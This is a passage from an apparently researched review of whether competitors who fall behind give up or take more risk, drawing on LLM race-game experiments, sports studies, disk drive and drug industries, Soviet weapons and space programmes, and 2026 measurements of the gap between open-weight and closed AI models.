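GPT-5-nano was less careful when it was behind, while GPT-5.4-nano hardly changed. When the prompt described its company's executive as willing to take large risks, GPT-5-nano was instead less careful when leading, choosing Unsafe 63% of the time compared with 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because a model that has played Unsafe more often is more likely to be in front.

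The prompt affected the models' choices far more than their position in the race did. Describing the executive as very bold instead of very cautious raised a model's share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models could follow the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and older than the others. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and updated it after a move only 22% of the time. A model can't respond to being behind if it doesn't know who is ahead. Qwen never chose Unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but it did in up to a third of decisions when the prompt gave the same rules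 with a different story.

### What a way out would test

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest longer races and rules for monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown. Neither study lets players quit as they could in Goel and colleagues' auction, where anyone who fell behind could stop bidding.

Suppose that from the sixth round onward, each player had to pay 4 points per round to continue, and a player who quit kept her earnings but gave up the prize. A player 2.5 steps behind a leader who always chooses Unsafe would lose at least 2 points every round and could never catch up, so she should quit at once. If the leader switched to Safe, the laggard could stay, choose Unsafe until the end, and gain about 11 points on average with a maximum risk of 60%. Whether she stayed or quit would therefore show which choice she expected from the leader.

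The charge would also distinguish laggards who have given up from those still trying to catch up, who look identical in the present game. Players who had given up on the prize would have no reason to stay for the round pay, so unsafe choices by those who remained would mostly be attempts to catch up. The experimenters could then compare how often laggards quit and how often they gambled at each size of gap.

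For that comparison, the experimenters should assign the gaps at random before the first round and make some of them larger than 2.5 steps. Bold players would then be no more likely than cautious ones to start ahead.

Another version could have the winner's setback wipe out everyone's earnings, including those of players who had quit. Players who quit would then avoid the charge but not the loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect firms to keep racing in that situation, and the experiment would show how large the charge has to be before people quit anyway.

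## Sports and online competitions

Professional athletes compete for much larger prizes than students in laboratory experiments do, and thousands of them compete under the same rules with the score on display. Economists can therefore compare how the same golfer plays with and without a dominant rival in the tournament, or which weights the same lifter attempts in first place and in tenth.

In sports and online competitions, as in other real competitions, researchers see results but not effort, so much of the research tries to rule out other reasons for a poor score, such as nerves or a harder course. Some well-known findings have not held up.

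### Golfers in the same tournament as Tiger Woods

In 2005, Tiger Woods won as much prize money as the 94 lowest earners on the American professional tour put together. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, compared golfers' scores in tournaments Woods entered with their scores in tournaments he skipped. When he played, the others took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament, which usually takes about 280 strokes. The effect is small, but a single stroke can decide who wins. Brown estimated that about $6 million of the $54.5 million Woods earned between 1999 and 2006 was due to his rivals playing worse than usual.

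Two details fit the idea that rivals tried less because Woods was likely to win. The effect disappeared when he was in a slump, according to Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009). The press release *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reported that his rivals had fewer eagles (holes finished two strokes under par) and fewer double bogeys (two over). Golfers taking risks to catch him would probably have had more of both.

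Woods's effect on other golfers is hard to measure because he tended to enter the harder tournaments. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, found that the highest-ranked golfers scored 6.0 strokes worse, on average, in tournaments with Woods than in those without him. Brown's estimate of 0.8 strokes is the difference left after adjusting for factors such as the course, the weather and the strength of the other players. A modest error in those adjustments could create an effect of that size or hide a real one.

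The economists Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman had reported a similar effect in 2009, but in 2014 they disputed Brown's result. They found that it did not hold when they added tournaments missing from her data, and that it depended on how she calculated the margin of error. All the golfers in a tournament face the same weather and hole positions, so a hundred bad scores in one windy week are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Brown had written that other ways of grouping the scores gave similar results. Babington and colleagues repeated her analysis and got estimates close to hers, but couldn't rule out that Woods had no effect on the best golfers.

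Researchers also disagree about whether golfers played worse when grouped with Tiger Woods. *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008) estimated that players in his group scored 0.46 strokes per round worse between 1998 and 2001. Jonathan Guryan, Kory Kroft and Matthew Notowidigdo used the tour's partly random pairings and found no such effect.

Babington and colleagues then looked for the effect among rivals of three other dominant athletes, the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. They chose sports in which each athlete performs alone and a clock or a count of strokes decides the result. They found no reliable effect on highly ranked rivals in any of these sports. In women's skiing, they found weak evidence that low-ranked racers did better when Vonn took part.

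Results from other sports are mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin list a negative effect in chess (Bilen and Matros) and positive effects in sprinting (Hill) and swimming (Yamane and Hayashi). Runners and swimmers race side by side, so a fast rival can set the pace, while a golfer gets no such help from Woods. The swimming result may also have little to do with being behind. In *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, Nishihata and Otani (2024) describe it as swimmers doing better when a rival with a slower personal best was chasing them.

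Prizes for lower places may explain why a dominant rival has so little effect. The winner of a tournament on the men's tour gets 18% of the prize money, the runner-up gets 10.8%, and about half the field gets some of it. Stefan Szymanski and Tommaso Valletti, whose model Babington and colleagues use, imagine themselves in a race against the sprinter Usain Bolt. If only the winner got a prize, neither economist would bother to run, but a second prize would make them race each other.

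### One set or one point behind

Superstar studies compare players of unequal ability. To study discouragement between equals, researchers need players who fall behind during a match.

Malueg and Yates (2010), in *Testing Contest Theory*, used betting odds to find best-of-three tennis matches between evenly matched players. The theory predicts that the winner of the first set will try harder than the loser in the second, and that both will try equally hard if there is a third. The results fitted both predictions.

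Hidden differences between the players could produce the same pattern. If one player is in better form that day and the bookmakers don't know it, that player is more likely to win the first set and also the second. If the players win one set each, the score no longer shows who is in better form, so the third set looks even. The even third set is evidence against another explanation, that winning a set gives a player momentum, because momentum would make the winner of the second set the favourite in the third.

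The best-known evidence that being behind can help comes from basketball. In *Can Losing Lead to Winning?*, Berger and Pope (2011) examined more than 18,000 professional games. Teams that were one point behind at half-time won more often than teams that were one point ahead, and about six percentage points more often than expected. The effect was smaller in college games. Berger and Pope also ran an experiment, and Clark and colleagues cite it and the basketball results as evidence that laggards can work harder than leaders.

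Larger studies have since rejected this result. Teeselink and colleagues (2023), cited by Nishihata and Otani, studied four sports and found that being slightly behind did not make a team more likely to win. A one-point deficit with half the game left is also very small.

Falling behind may also lead teams to take risks. In a 2005 study of football, Christian Grund and Oliver Gürtler found that losing teams were more likely to make a risky substitution. But *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* studied professional teams in a two-stage competition and found that those starting the second stage behind did not take the extra risks that theory predicts. The leading teams did not try harder or do more to obstruct their opponents either.

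### Weightlifters who choose their own risk

Of all sports, weightlifting comes closest to testing whether competitors who are behind give up or take more risk, because lifters announce the weight they will attempt. Each lifter gets three attempts at the snatch, which takes the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, which takes two. A public board shows the attempts and their results. After a success, a lifter must add at least 1 kg, and after a failure, a lifter may repeat the weight or choose a heavier one. The final score is the best snatch plus the best clean and jerk, so a heavier attempt raises the score more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail and add nothing.

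Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, collected 41,550 observations of 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. The averages were:

| Attempt | Weight announced | Successful lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Snatch, first | 122.4 kg | 73% |
| Snatch, second | 126.0 kg | 57% |
| Snatch, third | 128.0 kg | 40% |
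| Clean and jerk, first | 150.6 kg | 81% |
| Clean and jerk, second | 154.8 kg | 56% |
| Clean and jerk, third | 156.8 kg | 32% |

With so many failures, the standings change quickly. Over one competition, the difference between a lifter's best and worst position averaged 6.4 places.

Stronger lifters rank higher and also lift more, so comparing the first athlete with the tenth would mostly measure strength. Genakos and Pagliero instead compared each athlete with himself or herself at different points in the same competition, allowing for the previous weight and whether that lift succeeded. Compared with being in first place, lifters announced this much more:

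| Position after the previous attempt | Extra weight |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 8th | 0.81 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |
| Below 17th | No clear difference |

Neighbouring places differ most between first and second and between third and fourth. The leader can't move up, and the athlete in fourth is one place short of a medal.

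These estimates may be biased, because a lifter's position depends on how earlier attempts went. A second method that corrects for this gives a sharper peak. By this estimate, lifters in sixth place announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Lifters between eleventh and fifteenth place announced about as much as they would have in the lead.

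A lifter's rank doesn't show the gaps in kilograms between competitors, so Genakos and Pagliero also looked at the distances to the athletes just above and below. Lifters who were close to the one above and far ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg more than lifters with close rivals on both sides. Lifters who were far behind the one above and only just ahead of the one below announced 1.2 kg less.

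Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so a lifter in sixth place who added 1.8 kg reduced their chance by only about two points. Lifters were at least ten points more likely to succeed with a given weight when they were sixth than when they were first. This result did not change after allowing for tiredness, measured by how much each lifter had already attempted to lift. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that the pressure of leading makes athletes perform worse.

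Very few lifters gave up. They skipped only about 1% of attempts, even though skipping carries no penalty. Genakos and Pagliero write that athletes who skip have typically already secured their position, and they left these cases out. If lifters had kept attempting lifts without really trying, they should have failed more often at a given weight. Instead, the success rate at a given weight kept rising further down the ranking.

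In Liu's model of gambling and exit, described earlier, the follower gambles until the gap is too wide and then quits. The weightlifters took more risk the lower they ranked, down to sixth place. Below that, they gradually returned to the leader's level of caution, but they kept lifting. Liu's model doesn't explain this return to caution, because a follower with no cost of staying in would keep gambling at any distance. The lifters probably became more cautious because an extra kilogram or two can't close a large gap, while a failed lift can drop them several places. One version of the corner-cutting example showed the same return to caution at larger gaps.

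Genakos and Pagliero found similar results in competitive diving. In a 2017 World Economic Forum article, Genakos compared these athletes to a drug company that is behind in a patent race and may turn to riskier projects. The comparison suggests that a firm is most likely to do this when a single success could still let it catch up.

Nishihata and Otani studied a large set of bench press competitions in which most lifters are amateurs and there is no prize money. Lifters attempted heavier weights when under pressure from a rival ranked just above or below them. They succeeded less often when trying to overtake someone, especially on the third and last attempt, and slightly more often when defending their place. In simulations without this pressure, many lifters chose lighter weights but still failed more often, which suggests that close rivals helped them.

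### Programmers and public leaderboards

Competitors in online contests can leave more easily than athletes can. A company posts a problem, programmers anywhere submit solutions, and the best solutions win money. A programmer who loses interest just stops submitting.

*Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill Levels in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2016) examines 2,775 programmers in 755 contests. The organisers assigned programmers to groups at random, so the number and skill of a programmer's rivals varied by chance. Most programmers did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. More rivals make a close finish at the top more likely, which gives the best programmers a reason to work harder, but they also reduce the chance that a programmer of middling skill wins a prize. Babington and colleagues cite the same research as evidence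 that star programmers depress the performance of less skilled ones.

In prediction contests, entrants build statistical models to forecast something, such as which customers will cancel a subscription. Many of these contests have a live public leaderboard that ranks the entries. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2021) point out that a leaderboard may lead some competitors to quit when they see a strong entry and others to continue when they see that they are close. They estimated a model from real contests and compared the outcome with and without a leaderboard. They also ran contests among students. On average, the leaderboard increased both the number and the quality of entries, so it encouraged competitors more than it discouraged them.

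Organisers usually calculate a leaderboard's public scores from one part of the data and use another part to choose the winner, so the leaderboard doesn't show exactly who is winning. An entrant in tenth place can therefore hope that the final order will be different, much as luck keeps the weaker player trying in a lottery contest.

Research on feedback outside such contests is mixed. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies, one in schools, in which people whose rewards didn't depend on their rank performed better after learning how they compared with others. Where rewards did depend on rank, one experiment found that such feedback lowered performance and another found no significant effect. Genakos and Pagliero's own results suggest that showing the standings makes athletes near the top perform worse. Lemus and Marshall measured the outcome of the whole contest, which can improve even if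 some leaders do worse.

### Small gaps, large gaps and leaving

Studies of sport give the clearest evidence on small and moderate gaps. A team that is one point down has little reason to change how it plays, and probably doesn't. A weightlifter who is a few kilograms from a medal takes slightly more risk. In best-of-three tennis matches, second-set results are consistent with the loser of the first set trying less. Athletes who were far behind took no extra risk, but they stayed in the competition.

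Athletes gain little by quitting partway through a competition. A weightlifter in fifteenth place has already spent years training and travelled to the event, and the remaining lifts take a few minutes. The competition also ends that day, whereas a technology firm has running costs and doesn't know when its race will end. An athlete's decision whether to train for another season is like the firm's, but studies of play within a match or tournament don't include the athletes who decided to stop.

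Athletes also start level in each competition, so Woods's score from one week did not count in the next. A technology firm may keep its lead for years, but its rivals can often copy part of its product, whereas an athlete who is behind can't copy the leader's strength.

The risks also fall on different people. A lifter who fails loses one attempt, and a skier who crashes is usually the only person hurt, so both have good reason to be careful. A firm that skips safety tests may put most of the risk on other people. Sport also has referees who can see most of what competitors do, and organisers who set prizes with safety in mind. The winner's prize is about 1.5 times the runner-up's in ski racing, compared with about 1.6 times in golf. Babington and colleagues suggest that the slightly smaller gap may be meant to discourage skiers from taking dangerous risks.

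## Firms and states in past technology races

Unlike an athlete who quits partway through a competition, a firm that leaves a technology race saves money. Economists have looked for such exits mostly in the disk drive and drug industries, where outsiders can follow what each firm is working on. Historians have described states making the same choices, though states can keep competing from behind for longer than firms can.

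### Disk drives

Disk drive makers spent decades trying to fit more data into the same space, so everyone could see who was ahead. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. His estimates control for technological opportunity, access to finance, and firms' entry and exit. The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use, and when there were many entrants. Firms have less reason to watch one another in both situations, so the trailing firms were probably responding to the leader.

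Lerner's result agrees with a theory by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a leader gains less from a better product because it takes sales from the leader's existing one. Leaders may also be slow for other reasons. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2011) studied why established drive makers innovated later than newcomers between 1981 and 1998. He compared the effects of losing existing sales, wanting to enter before rivals (which should speed established firms up), and differences in cost.

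The laggards that competed hard in Lerner's disk drive data were mostly close to the leader. Franco and Filson (2000), citing his work in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, write that in the 1970s and 1980s laggards just behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry.

When some laggards leave an industry, those that remain can seem to try harder than laggards in general. Suppose that ten firms trail a leader and the five furthest behind leave. Each of the remaining five has an 80% chance of improving its disk drives next year, and the leader has a 60% chance, so the laggards seem to try harder than the leader. If the five that left are counted as having no chance, the laggards' average falls to 40%. An economist can allow for departures, as Lerner did, but can't observe what the departed firms would have done if they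 had stayed.

Some firms far behind the leaders stayed in the disk drive industry anyway. Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues studied the industry's whole history in a Stanford working paper, measuring technology by how much data fit on a unit of disk surface. They too found that leaders were less likely to innovate in the following year than the firms right behind them. But laggards disappeared more slowly than they would in a winner-take-all race. The usual explanation, that such firms survive by finding a niche, did not fit the data well.

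Know-how also moved between firms when people changed jobs. Franco and Filson report that, over one 20-year period, former employees of existing disk drive makers started about a quarter of the new ones. Such a newcomer begins with part of the leader's knowledge, so it may be less far behind than its age suggests.

The number of hard disk drive makers fell from ten in 2000 to three by 2011. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, lists four that left, Quantum, IBM, Maxtor and Fujitsu, each of which sold its business to a rival. Industry experts described them to her as technological laggards, but her examples are of weaknesses that a ranking by storage density would not show. IBM's drives cost too much to make, and Fujitsu's had reliability problems.

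In Wu's data from 2005 to 2010, firms whose drives had above-median capacity increased it by more than other firms did, the reverse of Lerner's pattern. For desktop drives, the average quarterly gain was 124 gigabytes for firms above the median and 99 for those below. This is weak evidence that leaders had become more motivated to innovate. The gains varied so much from quarter to quarter (the standard deviations are above 250) that chance could easily produce the difference, and the same percentage improvement adds more gigabytes to a larger drive.

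### Drug companies that ignored their rivals

Economics textbooks often explain patent races with two drug companies chasing the same molecule. *Racing to Invest* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested the idea with confidential records from ten large companies. The records covered 20 years and about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, and they showed spending on each research programme, such as antidepressants of one type. Cockburn later described the work in *Risk and Return* (1999), a volume from Britain's Office of Health Economics.

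Cockburn compared a patent race to a gold rush. If the comparison holds, firms should increase their investments together when one of them makes a discovery, and one firm's success should reduce its rivals' success because it leaves them less to find.

The researchers looked for both effects after events that might start a race, such as the publication of a paper that became very highly cited, but found neither. The best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was its spending the year before. The researchers detected no effect from rivals' spending, and the 1994 paper reports that firms' investments were only weakly correlated after allowing for events that affected all of them. Companies with more successful rivals were also more productive. A company whose competitors earned 10% more patents per dollar than average earned about 2% more itself.

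A weak link between rivals' spending could mean that firms ignore each other, but it doesn't rule out discouragement. As Cockburn notes in the OHE chapter, many companies may have given up because a rival had too large a head start, and their spending would then also show little connection with the leader's.

The ten companies were also survivors with existing programmes, and they seldom started new ones or stopped old ones. If a company never started a programme because a rival was ahead, that decision would not appear in the spending records. The study covers drug discovery but not clinical trials, which cost much more. Cockburn adds that drug research offers many prizes, so a company that is late with one molecule may still sell another for the same disease.

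### Competition and the inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) argued in *Competition and Innovation* that competition leads some firms to innovate more, by making them try harder, and others to innovate less, by taking away the rewards. They treat competition as stronger the less firms can charge above their costs.

In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. The leader earns a profit and the laggard earns nothing. Level firms share the market, and what they earn depends on how far they can avoid a price war. Fiercer competition therefore has opposite effects:

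- Level firms try harder, because they earn little where they are and a step ahead would restore their profits.
- The laggard tries less, because a successful innovation would only bring it level, where competition has removed the profits.

A firm or state that has fallen behind is like a player trailing in a race where both sides must spend on every stage, win or lose, and winning a stage leads only to an expensive tie.

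The formulas of Aghion and colleagues show the size of these effects. Suppose that a leader's profit is half of its industry's revenue, and that a laggard that does no research still catches up by copying about 0.3 times a year. The results are:

| Profit of each level firm, as a share of a leader's | Innovations per year from a level firm's research | Innovations per year from a laggard's research | Share of time with one firm ahead | Total innovations per year in the industry |
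|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no price competition) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 58% | 0.785 |
| 30% | 0.59 | 0.31 | 66% | 0.804 |
| 0% (full price competition) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 73% | 0.790 |

As competition increases, total innovation, including copying, rises and then falls in an "inverted U". Full competition cuts the laggard's research by 37% and raises that of level firms by 59%. It also causes one firm in a level pair to pull ahead sooner and the gap to last longer, so more industries contain a discouraged laggard.

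Aghion and colleagues then counted the patents of 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often. They grouped the firms into 17 industries and found that patenting followed an inverted U, rising with competition to a peak near the typical level and then falling. To check that innovation was not causing the changes in competition, they used privatisations, the opening of the European single market and other events that innovation probably didn't cause, and the inverted U remained. As the model predicts, the technological gaps between firms were wider in more competitive industries, and the inverted U was steeper where firms were close together in technology.

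These results fit the idea that laggards lose heart, but they describe industry averages and do not follow individual laggards. The model also rules out large gaps, because a laggard two steps behind immediately copies the older technology. The laggard also cannot quit, since a very small amount of research costs almost nothing. The inverted U is therefore evidence that competition can weaken the motive to catch up, but it provides little evidence about how far behind a firm must be before it leaves.

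Other data show different relations between competition and innovation. In a 2013 study, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relation among American manufacturers and suggested that they were further apart technologically than British ones. When he allowed gaps of more than one step between firms, the model could produce a rising, falling or inverted-U relation. Wu cites a 2009 study of supercomputers by Macieira, in which additional competitors first raised and then lowered the innovation rates of both leaders and laggards. That result doesn't fit the idea that competition discourages only those who are behind.

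### Drug projects after a rival's news

Individual drug projects allow a closer look at when firms give up, because companies decide whether to continue each one. The main decision comes after phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Only about a third of the drugs that enter phase II go on to phase III, which is larger and more expensive.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, examined what companies did with phase II projects between 1997 and 2014 after a rival abandoned a drug. A rival's failure leaves more of the market for everyone else, so companies should become keener to continue. It may also show that the technology doesn't work. His estimates separate the two:

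| What the failed project had in common with the company's own | Change in the rate at which companies stopped their own projects |
|---|---|
| Disease and technology | More than doubled |
| Technology only | Up 18% |
| Disease only | No change on average |

Companies responded to a rival's failure mainly because of what it revealed about the technology. When a rival with a different technology dropped out, companies became more likely to continue only if the market had few other competitors. Krieger calculates that without learning from rivals' failures, companies would have run phase II trials for 1,683 more project-quarters, an increase of 3.7%. In one of his examples, the cancer drug epacodastat failed in 2018, and two other companies soon stopped trials of similar drugs, both citing the disappointing results.

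Krieger studied rivals that fell out of the race, while Garfinkel and Hammoudeh (2025), in *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, studied rivals that pulled ahead. Since 2012, the American drug regulator has given "breakthrough" status to drugs that look much better than existing treatments in early trials. The status speeds up a drug's approval and leaves other projects for the same disease one step behind. When a company received it, its share price rose and its rivals' share prices fell.

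One study matched 426 awards to drug projects in 206 groups of diseases and followed the rival projects that were in phase II at the time. Those rivals became more likely to advance to phase III in markets with few competing projects, but less likely to in crowded ones. This matches Aghion and colleagues' model, in which catching up is worth less when competition is fierce.

A project that used one of the technologies in the winning drug was more likely to continue, regardless of how crowded the market was. The leader's success had shown that the technology worked, and such a project was not as far behind. Harvoni, a treatment for hepatitis C that received the status in 2013, cured over 95% of patients, compared with about 45% for older drugs. Companies then began more than 30 new projects, of which over half shared a target with Harvoni and only one used the older technology.

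Garfinkel and Hammoudeh found little sign that rivals gave up, even when the winning drug became a blockbuster. An earlier version of their paper, *Competition Threats and Rival Innovation Responses*, put more weight on discouragement. They found almost no response at the company level, perhaps because a company that loses interest in one disease moves its research money to another.

The regulator doesn't choose diseases at random, and a field that is about to succeed may attract both awards and determined rivals. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh found no acceleration among rivals before the awards, which makes this explanation less likely. The awards also create only a modest lead, because a second or third drug for a disease can still win approval and sell well.

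### The Soviet atomic programme

The Soviet Union was far behind when the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. It had run a small nuclear project since 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and its spies had kept it informed about the American one. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin's government put the work under a special committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the security services. In January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a grand scale and not to look for cheaper ways. The first Soviet bomb exploded on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. That July, the CIA had judged mid-1953 to be the most likely date.

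A large and visible lead made the laggard speed up. The end of the war in Europe probably helped by freeing people and materials that the project could not have had earlier.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, insisted on copying it, although Soviet physicists were working on a better design of their own, which they tested successfully in 1951. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that without the spies the Soviet Union could still have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did.

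Beria made the low-risk choice to copy a method that already worked. This best suited the Soviet Union's aim, which was to build a bomb, not to overtake the United States. Copying reduced the risk but left most of the expense. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, and it used hundreds of thousands of workers to do so, many of them prisoners.

In its hurry to catch up with the United States, the Soviet Union cut corners on safety, even though it took few chances with the design of the bomb. This harmed people who had no say in the decision. Workers at the plutonium plant in the Urals received dangerous doses of radiation, and from 1949 the plant released radioactive waste into the Techa River, which supplied water to villages downstream.

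The Soviet leaders kept working on an atomic bomb because second place was worth nearly as much to them as first. They wanted to end the American monopoly, and they did so by testing a bomb in 1949. Britain also thought a bomb was worth building, and in 1952 it became the third country to test one. The value of second place also depended on American restraint. It would have been worth nothing if the United States had used its monopoly to force the Soviet Union to stop.

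The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in mid-1947. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. This response resembles Grossman and Shapiro's model of a patent race, in which the leader does more research once the follower draws level.

### The Soviet lunar programme

In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, but its government did not approve a landing programme of its own until August 1964. In *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), the historian Asif Siddiqi describes the programme that followed as short of money, with its chief rocket designers quarrelling. Sergei Korolev, who led the landing project, could not agree with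 Valentin Glushko, the country's leading engine builder, on which fuels to use, so he turned to a designer of aircraft engines instead.

The Soviet N1 moon rocket had 30 engines in its first stage. To save time and money, its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, decided not to build a stand for test-firing the complete stage. The makers built the engines in batches of six, test-fired two from each batch, and approved the other four for flight if both worked. NASA fired each first stage of its Saturn V rocket on the ground before launching it.

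All four N1 launches failed while the first stage was still firing, in February and July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972. The second rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad, and the next attempt came almost two years later. A ground test of the first stage would probably have exposed some of the faults earlier. But Korolev decided against one early on, when the Soviet Union was not clearly behind, so the budget may explain his decision just as well as the race does.

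In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three American astronauts, and NASA stopped crewed flights. This gave the Soviet Union, which had flown nobody for almost two years, a chance to retake the lead in the space race. All three attempts to launch its new Soyuz spacecraft without a crew had gone badly wrong, but in April it launched Soyuz 1 with Vladimir Komarov aboard. He died on 24 April when its parachute failed, and the next Soviet crew did not fly until October 1968, 18 months later. The Soviet Union had taken its greatest risk when overtaking seemed possible, and the failure delayed its crewed flights longer than caution would have.

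The Soviet leadership then became more careful. In September 1968, the uncrewed Zond 5 flew around the Moon and returned with live tortoises. Cosmonauts were ready to make the same trip, but another Zond lost cabin pressure and crashed in November, and officials would not risk a crew. Three Americans orbited the Moon in Apollo 8 that December.

In July 1969, days before Apollo 11, the Soviet Union took one more gamble and launched Luna 15, a robot probe designed to bring back a sample of lunar soil. The probe could have won part of the prize in a different and cheaper way, but it crashed on 21 July, while the Apollo 11 astronauts were still on the Moon.

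The programme did not stop then. Engineers flew the N1 twice more and planned longer stays on the Moon than the Americans had managed, which would have been a new kind of first. Meanwhile the government moved its attention to space stations and launched the first one, Salyut 1, in 1971. Glushko took over Korolev's old design bureau in May 1974 and halted the N1, almost five years after the Soviet Union had lost the race for the first landing. Formal cancellation followed in 1976. The Soviet Union behaved more like the laboratory subjects who kept spending after they had fallen behind than like Konrad's laggards, who have nothing more to win and stop at once.

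NASA, the leader, had also taken risks. It flew the first Saturn V in 1967 with all three stages live, rather than using the more cautious method of testing them one at a time in flight. It then sent Apollo 8 to the Moon on only the third Saturn V, partly because the CIA had reported that a Soviet crew might get there first. Skipping tests therefore does not by itself show that a competitor is behind.

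### Hindsight and missing laggards

The gaps between competitors look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. In 1964, many people would have called the Soviet Union the leader in space. A competitor's decision to quit or gamble depends on what it believes about the gap, and those beliefs were often wrong. In 1949, for example, the CIA's estimate of when the Soviets would have the bomb was four years too late. Similarly, economists who rank firms by patents or storage density chose those measures later, and the firms' managers may have been worried about costs or customers instead.

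Competitors that fall behind and quit early are the hardest to find. Governments that saw the American lead in 1945 and never began a nuclear weapons project left little for historians to describe. Sweden worked towards a bomb for about two decades before giving up in the 1960s, but its effort has received far less attention than the Soviet success. Governments that quit also have reason to hide it. Soviet officials denied for 20 years that they had tried to land a man on the Moon, then admitted it in 1989.

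The two Soviet programmes fit the idea that laggards continue while there is something left to win, but they can't test it, because they differ in ways besides the value of second place that could explain the outcomes. The atomic project had a single ruthless manager, stolen designs and priority for the country's resources, while the lunar project had feuding designers and a late start. Comparing the lunar programme before and after July 1969 avoids some of these differences, but it still leaves the cause unclear. Two more N1 rockets were almost ready to fly when Glushko halted the work. The programme might have ended because the Americans had won, because four launches had failed, or because Glushko, who had opposed the design from the beginning, had taken charge.

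## What trailing AI developers have done

Outsiders can measure the gap between two AI developers within weeks of a release by giving both models the same tests, whereas American and Soviet officials had to guess how far apart their programmes were. Most of these measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lead with closed models. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies that trail them.

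### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months, or about 7 points. Individual models can be much further behind. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in April 2026, matched the score that OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier.

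In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking skills between leading open-weight models and the frontier. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more measurements from autumn 2026, one of hacking and one of how well models understand photos of furniture assembly.

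| Skill | Date of result | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. But AISI warned that followers might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, later trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

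Public tests may also understate the gap between leaders and followers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones and estimated that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private testers may run open models through outside companies that serve them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. All of these measurements leave out models that the leaders have not released.

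The gap in spending is far larger than a lag of a few months suggests. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. It also estimates that a large data centre built by the Chinese company Huawei has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

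### Why following costs less than leading

If progress depended only on spending, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would fall steadily further behind. Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power used to train each model show why this hasn't happened:
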